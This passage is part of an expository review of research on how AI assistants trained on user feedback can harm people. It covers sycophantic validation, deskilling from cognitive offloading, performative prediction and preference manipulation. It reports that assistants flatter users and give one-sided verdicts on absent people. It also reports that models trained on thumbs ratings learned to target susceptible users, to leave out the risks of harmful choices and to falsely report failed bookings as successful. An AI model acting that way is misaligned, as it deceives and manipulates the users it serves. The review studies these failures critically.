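Giving the response a warm, human tone instead of a neutral one made no detectable difference to participants' judgements of the conflict. Participants who were told that the response came from an AI had a lower opinion of its quality than those who believed it came from a person, but its influence on their judgements was not detectably weaker. Labelling a response as AI-written is therefore unlikely to solve the problem by itself.

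Users may not recognise when an AI is validating them. In the 2025 version, Cheng and colleagues found that participants described the AI as objective or unbiased in 7% of written reflections on the approving model and 8% of those on the disapproving one. The approving model was also less likely to mention the other person or take their point of view into account, which may be how its responses reduced participants' wish to make amends.

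The experiments had no neutral group, an important weakness that Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. They compared approval with disapproval, so they can't show how much each contributed to the gap. This matters most in the live chat, where the researchers deliberately sought ambiguous conflicts. A model instructed to condemn the user may have persuaded some people to apologise when they had done little wrong. People's preference for approval over condemnation also doesn't show that they prefer approval to a balanced answer. The researchers reply that participants often took responses meant to be neutral as approval, which would make a true neutral group hard to create.

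The experiments also measured intentions immediately after the advice. They included no follow-up on who apologised and no accounts from the people on the other side of the real conflicts. The evidence that the absent person loses something is therefore indirect, although a missed apology is a plausible loss.

### Ratings in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for related harms in everyday use of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Several of them worked at Anthropic. They analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, using AI models to classify the text so that people did not have to read private chats.

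The study defines a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's values or what they did next, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for each problem:

- *Reality distortion potential* arises when a conversation could lead the user to false beliefs, for example because the assistant confirms a delusion.
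- *Value judgement distortion potential* arises when the user hands moral judgements to the assistant, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- *Action distortion potential* arises when the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values, such as what to write in a message ending a relationship.

Severe cases were rare. Severe reality distortion potential, the most common, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rates for the other two types were between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Sharma and colleagues note that, at the same rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 a day with severe reality distortion potential.

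Moderate cases were more common, and their frequency varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three distortions, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. This difference fits the mechanism, because code usually gives quicker feedback than relationships do. But there is also a simpler explanation, that people seldom ask for moral judgements while programming.

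Sycophantic validation was the most common source of reality distortion potential, and assistants rarely made things up outright. The most common subject was what somebody else was thinking or feeling. In the conversations about value judgements, assistants gave firm verdicts on people after hearing only one side, calling partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and sometimes advising the user to leave. Like the sister-in-law, the people being judged were not in the conversation. Some of the verdicts may have been correct, and a user in an abusive relationship may need to hear one, but the assistant had no way to check.

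The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions had a higher share of thumbs-up than the set as a whole. The pattern held across subjects, so it isn't simply the result of users being happier with conversations about some subjects than others.

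Ratings fell below the average, however, when the transcript showed that a distorted value judgement or action had already occurred. In typical cases of distorted action, users sent a message the assistant had drafted, then came back to write that they regretted it or that "it wasn't me". Thumbs data can therefore reflect later harm if the harm occurs and the user recognises it before rating. But the finding is partly built into the method, because the classifier often relied on the user's regret to decide that harm had happened, and a user who has just written about regretting the advice is unlikely to approve of it.

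Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs still received more approval than average. Most of these users continued to believe what the assistant had confirmed, and some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Users who haven't discovered an error have no reason to rate the conversation lower because of it. Asking for ratings after the outcome is known would help with messages that users regret, but much less with false beliefs that they never come to doubt.

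Sharma and colleagues point out two limits of their ratings analysis. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so a thumbs-up may have been for something other than the distorting response. They also had no *counterfactual*, meaning evidence of how the same user would have rated a different response to the same message. Users who seek validation might rate any response highly. The results show that distortion potential did not put users off, but not that it caused the higher ratings.

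The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, particularly from about June 2025. The rise came around the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual, and it continued within the riskiest subjects. The researchers could not separate the effect of the models from changes in who left ratings or how much users were willing to disclose.

### Testing a preference model

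Higher ratings from users affect a model only if they are used to train it. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested whether a preference model of the kind developers use would reward disempowering responses. They generated 3,600 artificial conversations in which the user invited such a response, for example by asking what to do, and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 responses to each, then used a preference model to pick the best of N responses, as in the over-optimisation experiments in the second section.

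For a preference model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless responses, the share of disempowering responses among its choices hardly changed as N increased. The share would have risen if the model tended to score disempowering responses higher than others, and fallen if it tended to score them lower.

This result is partly reassuring because the preference model did not reproduce the leaning in the thumbs data, which shows that users' approval does not automatically lead to a trained habit of validation. But the preference model did not correct the behaviour either, since the responses it selected were about as disempowering as those Claude Sonnet 4.5 was already giving. The prompts were artificial and deliberately difficult, so the test indicates the direction of the incentive on hard cases but provides little evidence of how often those cases occur.

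### What happened in the GPT-4o update

As the first section described, OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, and the company's tests failed to prevent the update's release. In its post-mortem, OpenAI describes changes in training that may have caused the problem, including giving more weight to users' approval.

OpenAI trains its models with several rewards, which cover, among other things, whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI had reason to think this would help, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But according to its early assessment, the changes in the update together weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

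That account is consistent with the findings about Claude, where users tended to rate conversations with distortion potential more highly, while a standard preference model was roughly neutral. If OpenAI's reward signals differed in the same way, adding thumbs data would have shifted the overall reward towards such conversations. However, the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The post-mortem reports no experiment separating their effects, and OpenAI says only that each may have contributed.

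The A/B test was ill-suited to catching the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward. If those ratings favour agreeable answers, the training and the test err in the same direction, so a good test result is weak evidence that the training worked as intended. Usage figures may have a similar bias. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions associated with AI, cites a finding by Moore and colleagues that conversations tended to be longer when chatbots endorsed users' delusions. Causation could run either way, since longer conversations also give a chatbot more opportunities to endorse a delusion.

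The most useful warning before the release came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had not identified sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

On the Sunday night after the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect, then took about 24 hours to restore the previous version. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days of exposure could have affected many people. The post-mortem includes no estimate of how many took bad advice.

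OpenAI wrote in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy, consider a trial phase with volunteers, and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results look good. The last change is the most relevant here because it lets other evidence overrule the local metric.

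### Effects over weeks and months

A single conversation can't show whether the costs accumulate. People might discount what a flattering assistant says once they know it better, or they might come to expect the same treatment from friends. The answer matters for many users, since nearly half of American adults under 30 have asked an AI for relationship advice, according to a survey that Cheng and colleagues cite.

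Some of the longer-term effects are good. Denton and colleagues report in their review of the research that practising a difficult conversation with an AI can make a person more confident in the real one. AI companions can improve several aspects of well-being and reduce chronic loneliness for people who already have a moderate social network. This help may be especially valuable to people who have anxiety or who would face stigma for seeking mental-health care.

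The same review links extended emotional reliance on AI to dependency, withdrawal from other people and severe distress when the companion is unavailable. One proposed reason is that a companion that seldom expresses disappointment or needs of its own gives its user little practice with people who do. Denton and colleagues do not combine the benefits and harms into an overall estimate or attribute all of the harms to training on short-term ratings. A lonely person may rely heavily on even a candid companion.

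These differences make a single average effect hard to interpret. Suppose an AI companion leads users who have friends to see them more often, but leads isolated users to withdraw further. The average effect could be close to zero while the isolated users get steadily worse. Both groups might give each conversation a thumbs-up, so the ratings would not distinguish them. A system trained on those ratings might also learn to flatter the users who respond most to flattery.

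Random assignment over a longer period offers better evidence. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants, for which the researchers registered their plans in advance. In the longest study, they randomly assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal situations with it every other day for three weeks and completed surveys after each session, each week and at the end.

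This design addresses two weaknesses of the earlier experiments. The neutral group separates the effect of validation from that of criticism, and the group without AI shows how people's attitudes change over three weeks anyway. The study's main finding is that sycophantic AI makes dealing with other people feel more effortful and less rewarding over time. A rating of the AI's response would not measure this harm to the user. If users then put less into their relationships, their friends and relatives would also be worse off, but the surveys measured only the users' own attitudes.

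## Help that raises output now and lowers unaided ability later

An accurate and candid answer can still leave the user worse off later. If an assistant does a student's page of algebra, the page will probably have fewer mistakes, but the student misses most of the practice that would have made them a little more skilled. Psychologists call handing mental work to a tool *cognitive offloading*. Some offloading is sensible, such as writing a shopping list. But a homework mark, a completion time or a thumbs-up measures only the finished page, not whether the student could do the next one alone.

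### A model of practice and forgetting

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model a worker who uses AI for a share u of the job, from 0 to 1. The worker's skill, S, is what they would produce without AI. It can rise to a maximum, S_max, and κ sets how fast people learn and forget. Skill changes at the rate

dS/dt = κ(1 − u)(S_max − S) − κuS.

The term κ(1 − u)(S_max − S) represents learning, which comes only from work done without AI and slows as skill nears S_max. The term −κuS represents forgetting, which grows with AI use. If u stays constant, skill settles at S_max(1 − u), so someone who uses AI for half their work ends up with half their potential skill.

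What the worker produces with AI is

output = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u.

Here (1 − u)S is the worker's own contribution. The AI adds α regardless of who uses it, and β is how much more it adds for a skilled user. The parameter γ represents diminishing returns, which arise because people hand over the easiest tasks first.

Suppose S_max, α, β and γ all equal 1, κ is 0.3 a year, and the worker starts fully skilled. A worker planning a long career, who discounts the future by 10% a year, would use AI for 12.5% of the job. A manager who expects to stay for three years, which Caosun and Aral represent as a discount rate of 33%, would set the share at 26%. Without AI, output would stay at 1.00.

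| Time since adoption | Output, worker's choice | Unaided ability, worker's choice | Output, manager's choice | Unaided ability, manager's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| 3 years | 1.04 | 0.93 | 1.04 | 0.84 |
| 10 years | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Eventually | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.74 |

After three years, the two policies produce the same output and both still look better than no AI, but the worker has lost more than twice as much skill under the manager's policy. Output under that policy falls below its original level after about four and a half years, by which time the manager has left.

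The worker's own choice also ends in slightly lower output, but the early gains are worth more to the worker than the later loss. The manager's choice leaves the worker worse off over a whole career than without AI, which Caosun and Aral call the *augmentation trap*. In their model, workers who choose for themselves never fall into this trap, because they foresee the loss and can decline to use AI.

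Users may not foresee the loss of unaided ability. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) reports that AI can make tasks feel quicker simply because they take less effort, which would lead people to overestimate what they gain.

Beginners can do especially badly if a tool helps them more than it helps experts. They use it most, so they practise least, and as their skill falls, the tool becomes more attractive. In one of Caosun and Aral's illustrations, where the maximum skill is 5, workers who start below about 1.67 eventually lose all their skill, while those who start above it reach the maximum.

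These results depend on the assumption that people learn only from work they do without AI. People may also learn by reading an assistant's explanations carefully, and the experiments suggest that this makes a large difference.

### What learners miss

Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a semester-long experiment with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) reports that students in that experiment with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better in practice sessions but 17% worse in an exam they took without it. A school that judged the tool by practice scores would have concluded that it was helping students learn.

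In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found a similar reversal in sessions of about 15 minutes. They recruited 1,222 people online for three randomised experiments. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the solution to each problem, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone worked on the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem.

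| Task | Participants analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the top row is probably too large. Liu and colleagues had excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak participants with AI could meet that threshold by copying. They therefore repeated the experiment, this time using an unaided pretest to decide whom to exclude. The gap shrank to 6 points, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

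People don't forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes. But the AI group had practised less, and some of them may have tried less hard because they were annoyed to lose the tool, especially as their pay did not depend on their answers. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they can't say whether the effect would last until the next day.

The losses were concentrated among people who asked for solutions. In the fractions experiment with a pretest, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, almost the same as the 77% for people who never had AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the difference. The few who had access but said they didn't use it solved 89%, well above the group without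 access. This suggests that people who turned down help were already more able or more motivated, in ways that three easy pretest questions did not detect.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

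The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, about 15% of the available marks (17% in the paper). They were not significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes interacting with the assistant. But everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Shen and Tamkin think resolving those errors was an important part of learning. An assistant that prevents mistakes may therefore remove the most useful practice.

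### Assistance that leaves the learner some work

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and found that people used the assistant in very different ways. Four programmers who delegated all the coding averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%, and two who had the assistant write the code and then asked it how the code worked averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and the programmers chose their own approach, so the exact scores mean little. But *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites similar research on students, in which delegating whole tasks to AI reduced their understanding and some other ways of using it preserved it.

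A *scaffolded* tutor is meant to produce the better pattern by giving hints and explanations and leaving the learner to find the answer. Bastani and colleagues tested one, and Liu and colleagues report that it prevented some of the harm to students' unaided performance. Some commercial products now offer similar modes, such as ChatGPT's Study Mode.

Scaffolding works only if learners use it. Liu and colleagues call such measures "band-aids", because a student can easily get the answer from an ordinary assistant instead. The temptation to do so is strong. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in the next about 25% did so despite explicit warnings.

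Developers who run A/B tests on speed or immediate satisfaction could end up favoring an ordinary assistant over a tutor that withholds answers, because the tutor takes longer and may annoy people. Asking users how much they learned might give a different result. In Shen and Tamkin's main experiment, both groups said they had enjoyed the tasks, but the programmers without AI reported learning more. Some of those with AI wrote that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. This suggests that users can notice some of the lost learning when asked about it.

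### Several years on a mathematics platform

Some evidence suggests that AI help can do lasting harm to learning. Caosun and Aral cite a 2025 experiment by Barcaui in which students who had studied with ChatGPT remembered significantly less 45 days later than those who had studied without it. This is evidence against a common objection to this research, which is that short experiments can't show lasting harm because students might struggle when they first lose the tool and soon catch up.

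Rismanchian and colleagues looked for effects over a longer period in data from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform with more than four million students a year. They compared word problems, which students can solve by pasting them into a chatbot and copying back the answer, with graph problems, which require students to read a plot and move points on the screen. If students were using AI to avoid work, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to graph problems after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

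Over the next eleven quarters, relative study time on word problems fell by 27% among college students, 31% among high school students and 9% among middle school students. It did not change detectably among fifth-graders. In separate placement tests, students also got faster at word problems when they worked unsupervised, but not when someone was watching them. If they had become better at word problems, they should have been faster in both settings.

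The researchers then examined whether students remembered the material, using 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions in supervised placement tests. Over the eleven quarters, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem, relative to graph problems, fell by 25% in supervised tests but rose by 85% in unsupervised ones. If students had originally answered 60% of the questions correctly, these changes would bring them to about 53% in supervised tests and 74% in unsupervised ones. A college that looked only at unsupervised scores would have seen them rise while its students were learning less.

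This is the best evidence so far that the effect extends beyond experiments, but it is indirect. Rismanchian and colleagues could not see who used AI, so they inferred its influence from differences between problem types and between settings. The estimated fall in supervised results is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 44%. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. Still, a change in the curriculum or in the mix of students would not easily explain why results on the same kinds of problem improved without supervision and worsened with it.

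### Professionals who already have the skill

The evidence that AI help makes experienced professionals lose skills is weaker than the evidence that it stops students from acquiring them. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt et al., 2026) is a year-long study of an AI system that drafts radiation treatment plans for cancer patients. Its 42 participants were doctors, physicists, planning specialists and administrators at a North American hospital group. Planning became 15% faster and the plans appeared to improve, but after a few months some clinicians began to worry about their own judgement. One said "my intuition is rusting" and admitted to approving plans too quickly.

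The researchers in this study recorded what clinicians said and did with the system but did not test how well they could plan treatment without it, so Caosun and Aral go too far in citing it as evidence that the decline is already visible. The clinicians may have been right that their skills had declined, but people can feel out of practice without performing any worse.

Colonoscopy offers a more objective test because hospitals record what doctors find. Some doctors now use AI that marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, and the review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises their results. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in examinations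 they did without AI. The review notes that the season or the mix of patients could also have changed between the two periods.

A larger and more recent trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm. Among the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers detected no change in either group between the first period and the last.

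This trial isn't conclusive either. Its results for experienced doctors are compatible with a change in the odds of finding a growth between a 24% fall and a 12% rise, although a fall as large as the 31% estimated in Poland looks unlikely. The less experienced doctors were also gaining ordinary experience during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill. In another study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that trainees who learned with AI performed better later, but the study included only six endoscopists.

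Under the model, results might differ between tools partly because some displace more practice than others. A doctor using a detection aid still steers the instrument and watches the screen, so the AI may displace little practice. A system that drafts a whole treatment plan takes over much more of the work.

### When a lost skill matters

Losing a skill is often harmless. Few sailors need to navigate by the stars now that they have satellite positioning, and they can spend the time it took to learn on other things. A loss of skill can be harmless in the model too. If the AI in the worked example were 50% more productive (α = 1.5), the worker would choose to use it for 37.5% of the job. Unaided ability would eventually fall to 0.63, but output would settle at 1.05, above its original level.

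Older tools have also caused less damage than people feared. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. This is a good reason not to assume that every new aid makes people less capable. But a student with a calculator still has to work out which calculation a problem requires, while a chatbot can do that too. The calculator studies are better evidence for assistants that take over routine steps than for those that supply whole solutions.

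The loss matters most when people need the fading skill to check the system. Shen and Tamkin's result on debugging is worrying because a programmer who supervises AI-written code has to find the errors in it. Suppose an AI system drafts treatment plans and 5 in every 100 contain a serious fault (the figures are invented). A clinician who catches 80% of the faults misses one faulty plan in every 100. If the clinician's skill declines and they catch only 40%, they miss three. The AI would then have to make two-thirds fewer serious mistakes to keep patients as safe as before. If it improves that much, the clinician's decline does no harm on average, but it could still be dangerous in unusual cases where the AI does badly.

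In this example the clinician loses the skill, but patients suffer the consequences, so an internality has become an externality. The hospital might not notice for a long time, because plans would still arrive 15% faster and a clinician who misses more faults also reports fewer of them.

Employers can cause similar harm to others when they let junior staff delegate to AI the work that would have trained them. The Brookings opinion article *Borrowed expertise* argues that today's experts use AI well because they spent years developing their judgement without it, and that forecasts of higher productivity wrongly assume a steady supply of successors. Its prediction is untested, but the incentive it describes is plausible. An employer gets faster work now, while the shortage of experts may harm other employers, clients and everyone else who relies on what experts know. Caosun and Aral's model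 suggests that workers who can easily change jobs have more reason to resist this delegation, since their skills are valuable to other employers. Junior staff who depend on one manager's approval may have little choice.

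## Systems that change the people and data they are judged by

An AI system can appear to improve because it has changed the people or records that its developers use to evaluate it. A clinician who has lost the skill of spotting faulty treatment plans, for example, reports fewer faults, so the AI that drafts the plans looks better. Similarly, a news recommender may get better at predicting clicks because its readers' tastes have narrowed. Its score can be accurate for its current readers, but developers can't tell from the score whether the recommender improved or the readers changed.

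### Predictions that change what they predict

Machine learning usually assumes that data come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, drop that assumption. They write the distribution as D(θ), where θ stands for the settings of the model in use, and define a model's *performative risk* as its average error on the data that it produces itself:

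PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ).

One example is a bank that charges more interest to borrowers it expects to default. The higher payments make default more likely, so the prediction is partly self-fulfilling.

The bank example can use their formulas for a biased coin. Suppose that 60% of a high-risk group and 40% of a low-risk group would default if everyone paid the same interest (the figures are invented). For every 10 percentage points the bank's prediction for a group is above or below 50%, the group's actual default rate moves 3 points in the same direction. The table covers the high-risk group. Error is the average squared gap between the prediction and the outcome, where a default counts as 1 and a repayment as 0.

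| Model | Predicted default rate | Actual rate once in use | Error on the data it produces | Error on the original borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the original data | 60% | 63% | 0.234 | 0.240 |
| Retrained until it stops changing | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 | 0.242 |
| Lowest performative risk | 75% | 67.5% | 0.225 | 0.263 |

A bank that notices the rise to 63% will probably retrain its model on the new data, which raises the rate again. Repeated retraining settles at 64.3%, where predictions match outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues call the resulting model *performatively stable*, because retraining returns the same model.

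The model in the bottom row has the lowest error on its own data, although its prediction is too high even for the borrowers it affects. It pushes more of them into default, which makes the outcome easier to predict. By the original standard, it is worse than predicting 50% for everyone, which would give an error of 0.25. The low-risk group pays lower interest and defaults less, so the harm falls on the high-risk group.

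Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is suitably smooth and curved and the data change only slightly when the model changes. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) drops the condition on the data and proves that a learning procedure becomes stable if its average extra loss, compared with the best fixed model in hindsight, shrinks to zero. Stability is therefore easier to reach than the earlier result suggested, but it shows only that a model fits the conditions it helped create.

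*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, warns against equating these effects with Goodhart's law. In the over-optimisation experiments described earlier, true quality was a fixed standard and the proxy became a worse guide to it. In the bank example, the stable model's predictions are correct, but the borrowers have changed.

### Patrols that produce their own evidence

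Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send officers. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a single officer who covers two areas. An urn contains one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by area. Each day the system draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, the system adds another ball of the same colour. The officer finds crime at each area's true rate, so the records are accurate wherever police go.

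Suppose a visit to A finds a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. If patrols were proportional to crime, B would get 52.4% of them. But the share of new records that come from B is

(B's share of patrols × 0.11) / (A's share of patrols × 0.10 + B's share of patrols × 0.11).

Even if patrols start at the correct split, 54.8% of new records come from B. The system then sends more patrols to B, which produces a still larger share of the records. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all the patrols. If the two areas have equal crime rates, the split settles at a random value that depends partly on how many records each area had at the start, and the system never corrects it to an even split.

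Once all patrols go to B, every crime they discover is where the system predicted. Testing the system against records of those crimes would reveal no mistake. Yet residents of A have lost their patrols, and residents of B face far more policing even though the two areas have almost the same crime rate.

Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with estimates of drug crime in the two Oakland districts with the most recorded incidents. The busier district should have received 56.7% of patrols, but the model sent it 100%. Crimes reported by residents reduce this effect, because people can report them wherever the police are. If reports and police discoveries count equally, the formula in the paper gives the busier district about 60% of patrols. In a simulation of PredPol, a commercial program, the predictions seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reports.

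The proposed correction discards crime records in proportion to patrols. If 90% of patrols go to one area, the system ignores 90% of the crimes police discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other area. This brought the simulated patrols close to the true crime rates. The correction works only if police and residents record crime at the true rate in both areas, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that real reporting is skewed. Their study demonstrates the mechanism in simulations but does not measure how much any city's patrols were distorted.

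### An audience that is easier to predict

A recommender can raise its accuracy by making better predictions or by making its users more predictable. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that a recommender can change who its users are as well as what they like. Inflammatory articles may drive moderate readers away, and exposure to a false story can make it seem more credible.

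How developers train a system partly determines whether it exploits this. A recommender that learns from one click at a time isn't rewarded for making tomorrow's readers more predictable. Krueger and colleagues compared ordinary training with *population-based training*, which runs many copies of a system and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A copy that happens to have made its own readers more predictable scores well, so it is likely to be kept and duplicated.

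In a simulated news service, population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. Above 60% accuracy, it produced larger changes than ordinary training did at the same accuracy, so checking accuracy alone would not have exposed the difference.

Articles changed readers in the simulation by design, so its results are evidence about training methods, not about real news audiences. The researchers tried moving each copy between audiences so that it could not benefit from readers it had already changed. This worked in two very simple tests but not in the simulated news service.

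### Whose preferences should count

If a system changes what someone wants, developers have to decide which version of the person should judge it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, each state of mind has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move a person from one state to another.

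Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender that can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He doesn't currently want to become one, so he rates the first conspiracy video −100. Once he has changed, he rates each later one +100. A system that aims to maximise the sum of Bob's ratings, each counted as he gives it, will therefore change him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximise clicks over time implicitly have this objective.

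The alternative is to judge the system by Bob's original preferences. That protects him if he starts out sceptical. But if he already believes in conspiracies, the system will work to keep him that way, even if he later has doubts. Serving someone's original preferences can also make him miserable later. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that served this ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

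Judging a system by the preferences people end up with allows them to learn from experience, but it also permits any manipulation that leaves them satisfied. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF resembles this option, since raters judge a response after it may have already flattered or misled them. Optimizing only one step ahead rules out slow manipulation but still rewards clickbait, which reduces trust after the click.

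Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives. Each can reward influence that people may not want or make the system so cautious that it does almost nothing. The mathematics also cannot determine which version of a person's preferences should count. The numbers could be the same if the videos introduced Bob to classical music instead of conspiracies, and many people would welcome that change.

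*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) extends the problem to whole societies. Großmann suggests that widespread use of AI could gradually make people more willing to let AI systems act on their own, so later systems would face a more lenient standard. He calls this *performative target shift* and argues that developers should assess alignment against a target fixed in advance. A fixed target would stop the standard from changing unnoticed, but it can also preserve values that people had good reasons to abandon.

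### Training that finds the susceptible users

An AI system can raise its score by changing the behavior of just a few users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to try it.

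The researchers also simulated therapy-like conversations in which only some users rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. Background notes hinted at each user's character, such as being gullible or very independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and give the rest appropriate advice, because this combination earned the highest reward.

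Such behaviour is hard to detect from an average. If 2% of users were susceptible and the model harmed all of them but nobody else, only 2% of conversations would be harmful, and test prompts without hints that the user is susceptible might reveal nothing. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. Filtering out conversations that another AI model judged harmful often helped. In a travel-booking task, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking.

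These results came from small models, now about two years old, and AI models played all the users. The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble, so the experiment can't show how often it would occur in practice. However, OpenAI did train on real users' ratings in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

### Writing assistants that shift opinions

More recent experiments show that AI can change the opinions of real people who have not asked for advice. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early one, in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those whose autocomplete favoured one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side as people who wrote without AI, and were more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

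*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) reports two further experiments, with 2,582 participants, on subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most did not notice that it was biased or had influenced them. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that the shift was nearly half a point on a five-point scale and also appeared among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words. Similar suggestions shown as fixed text had less effect, so exposure to the arguments doesn't fully explain the shift.

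The researchers made these assistants biased on purpose and measured attitudes soon after the writing task. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a related study, defends using an openly opinionated assistant as an extreme case that makes the process easier to observe. It also notes that supposedly neutral models have systematic political and moral biases, although those may be weaker.

A small shift in each user's views could matter if many people use the same assistant. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the possibility that one biased model could sway a whole population's position on a policy. A developer that checked for political bias by comparing its assistant's views with public opinion might then find a smaller gap, because the public's views had moved toward the assistant's.

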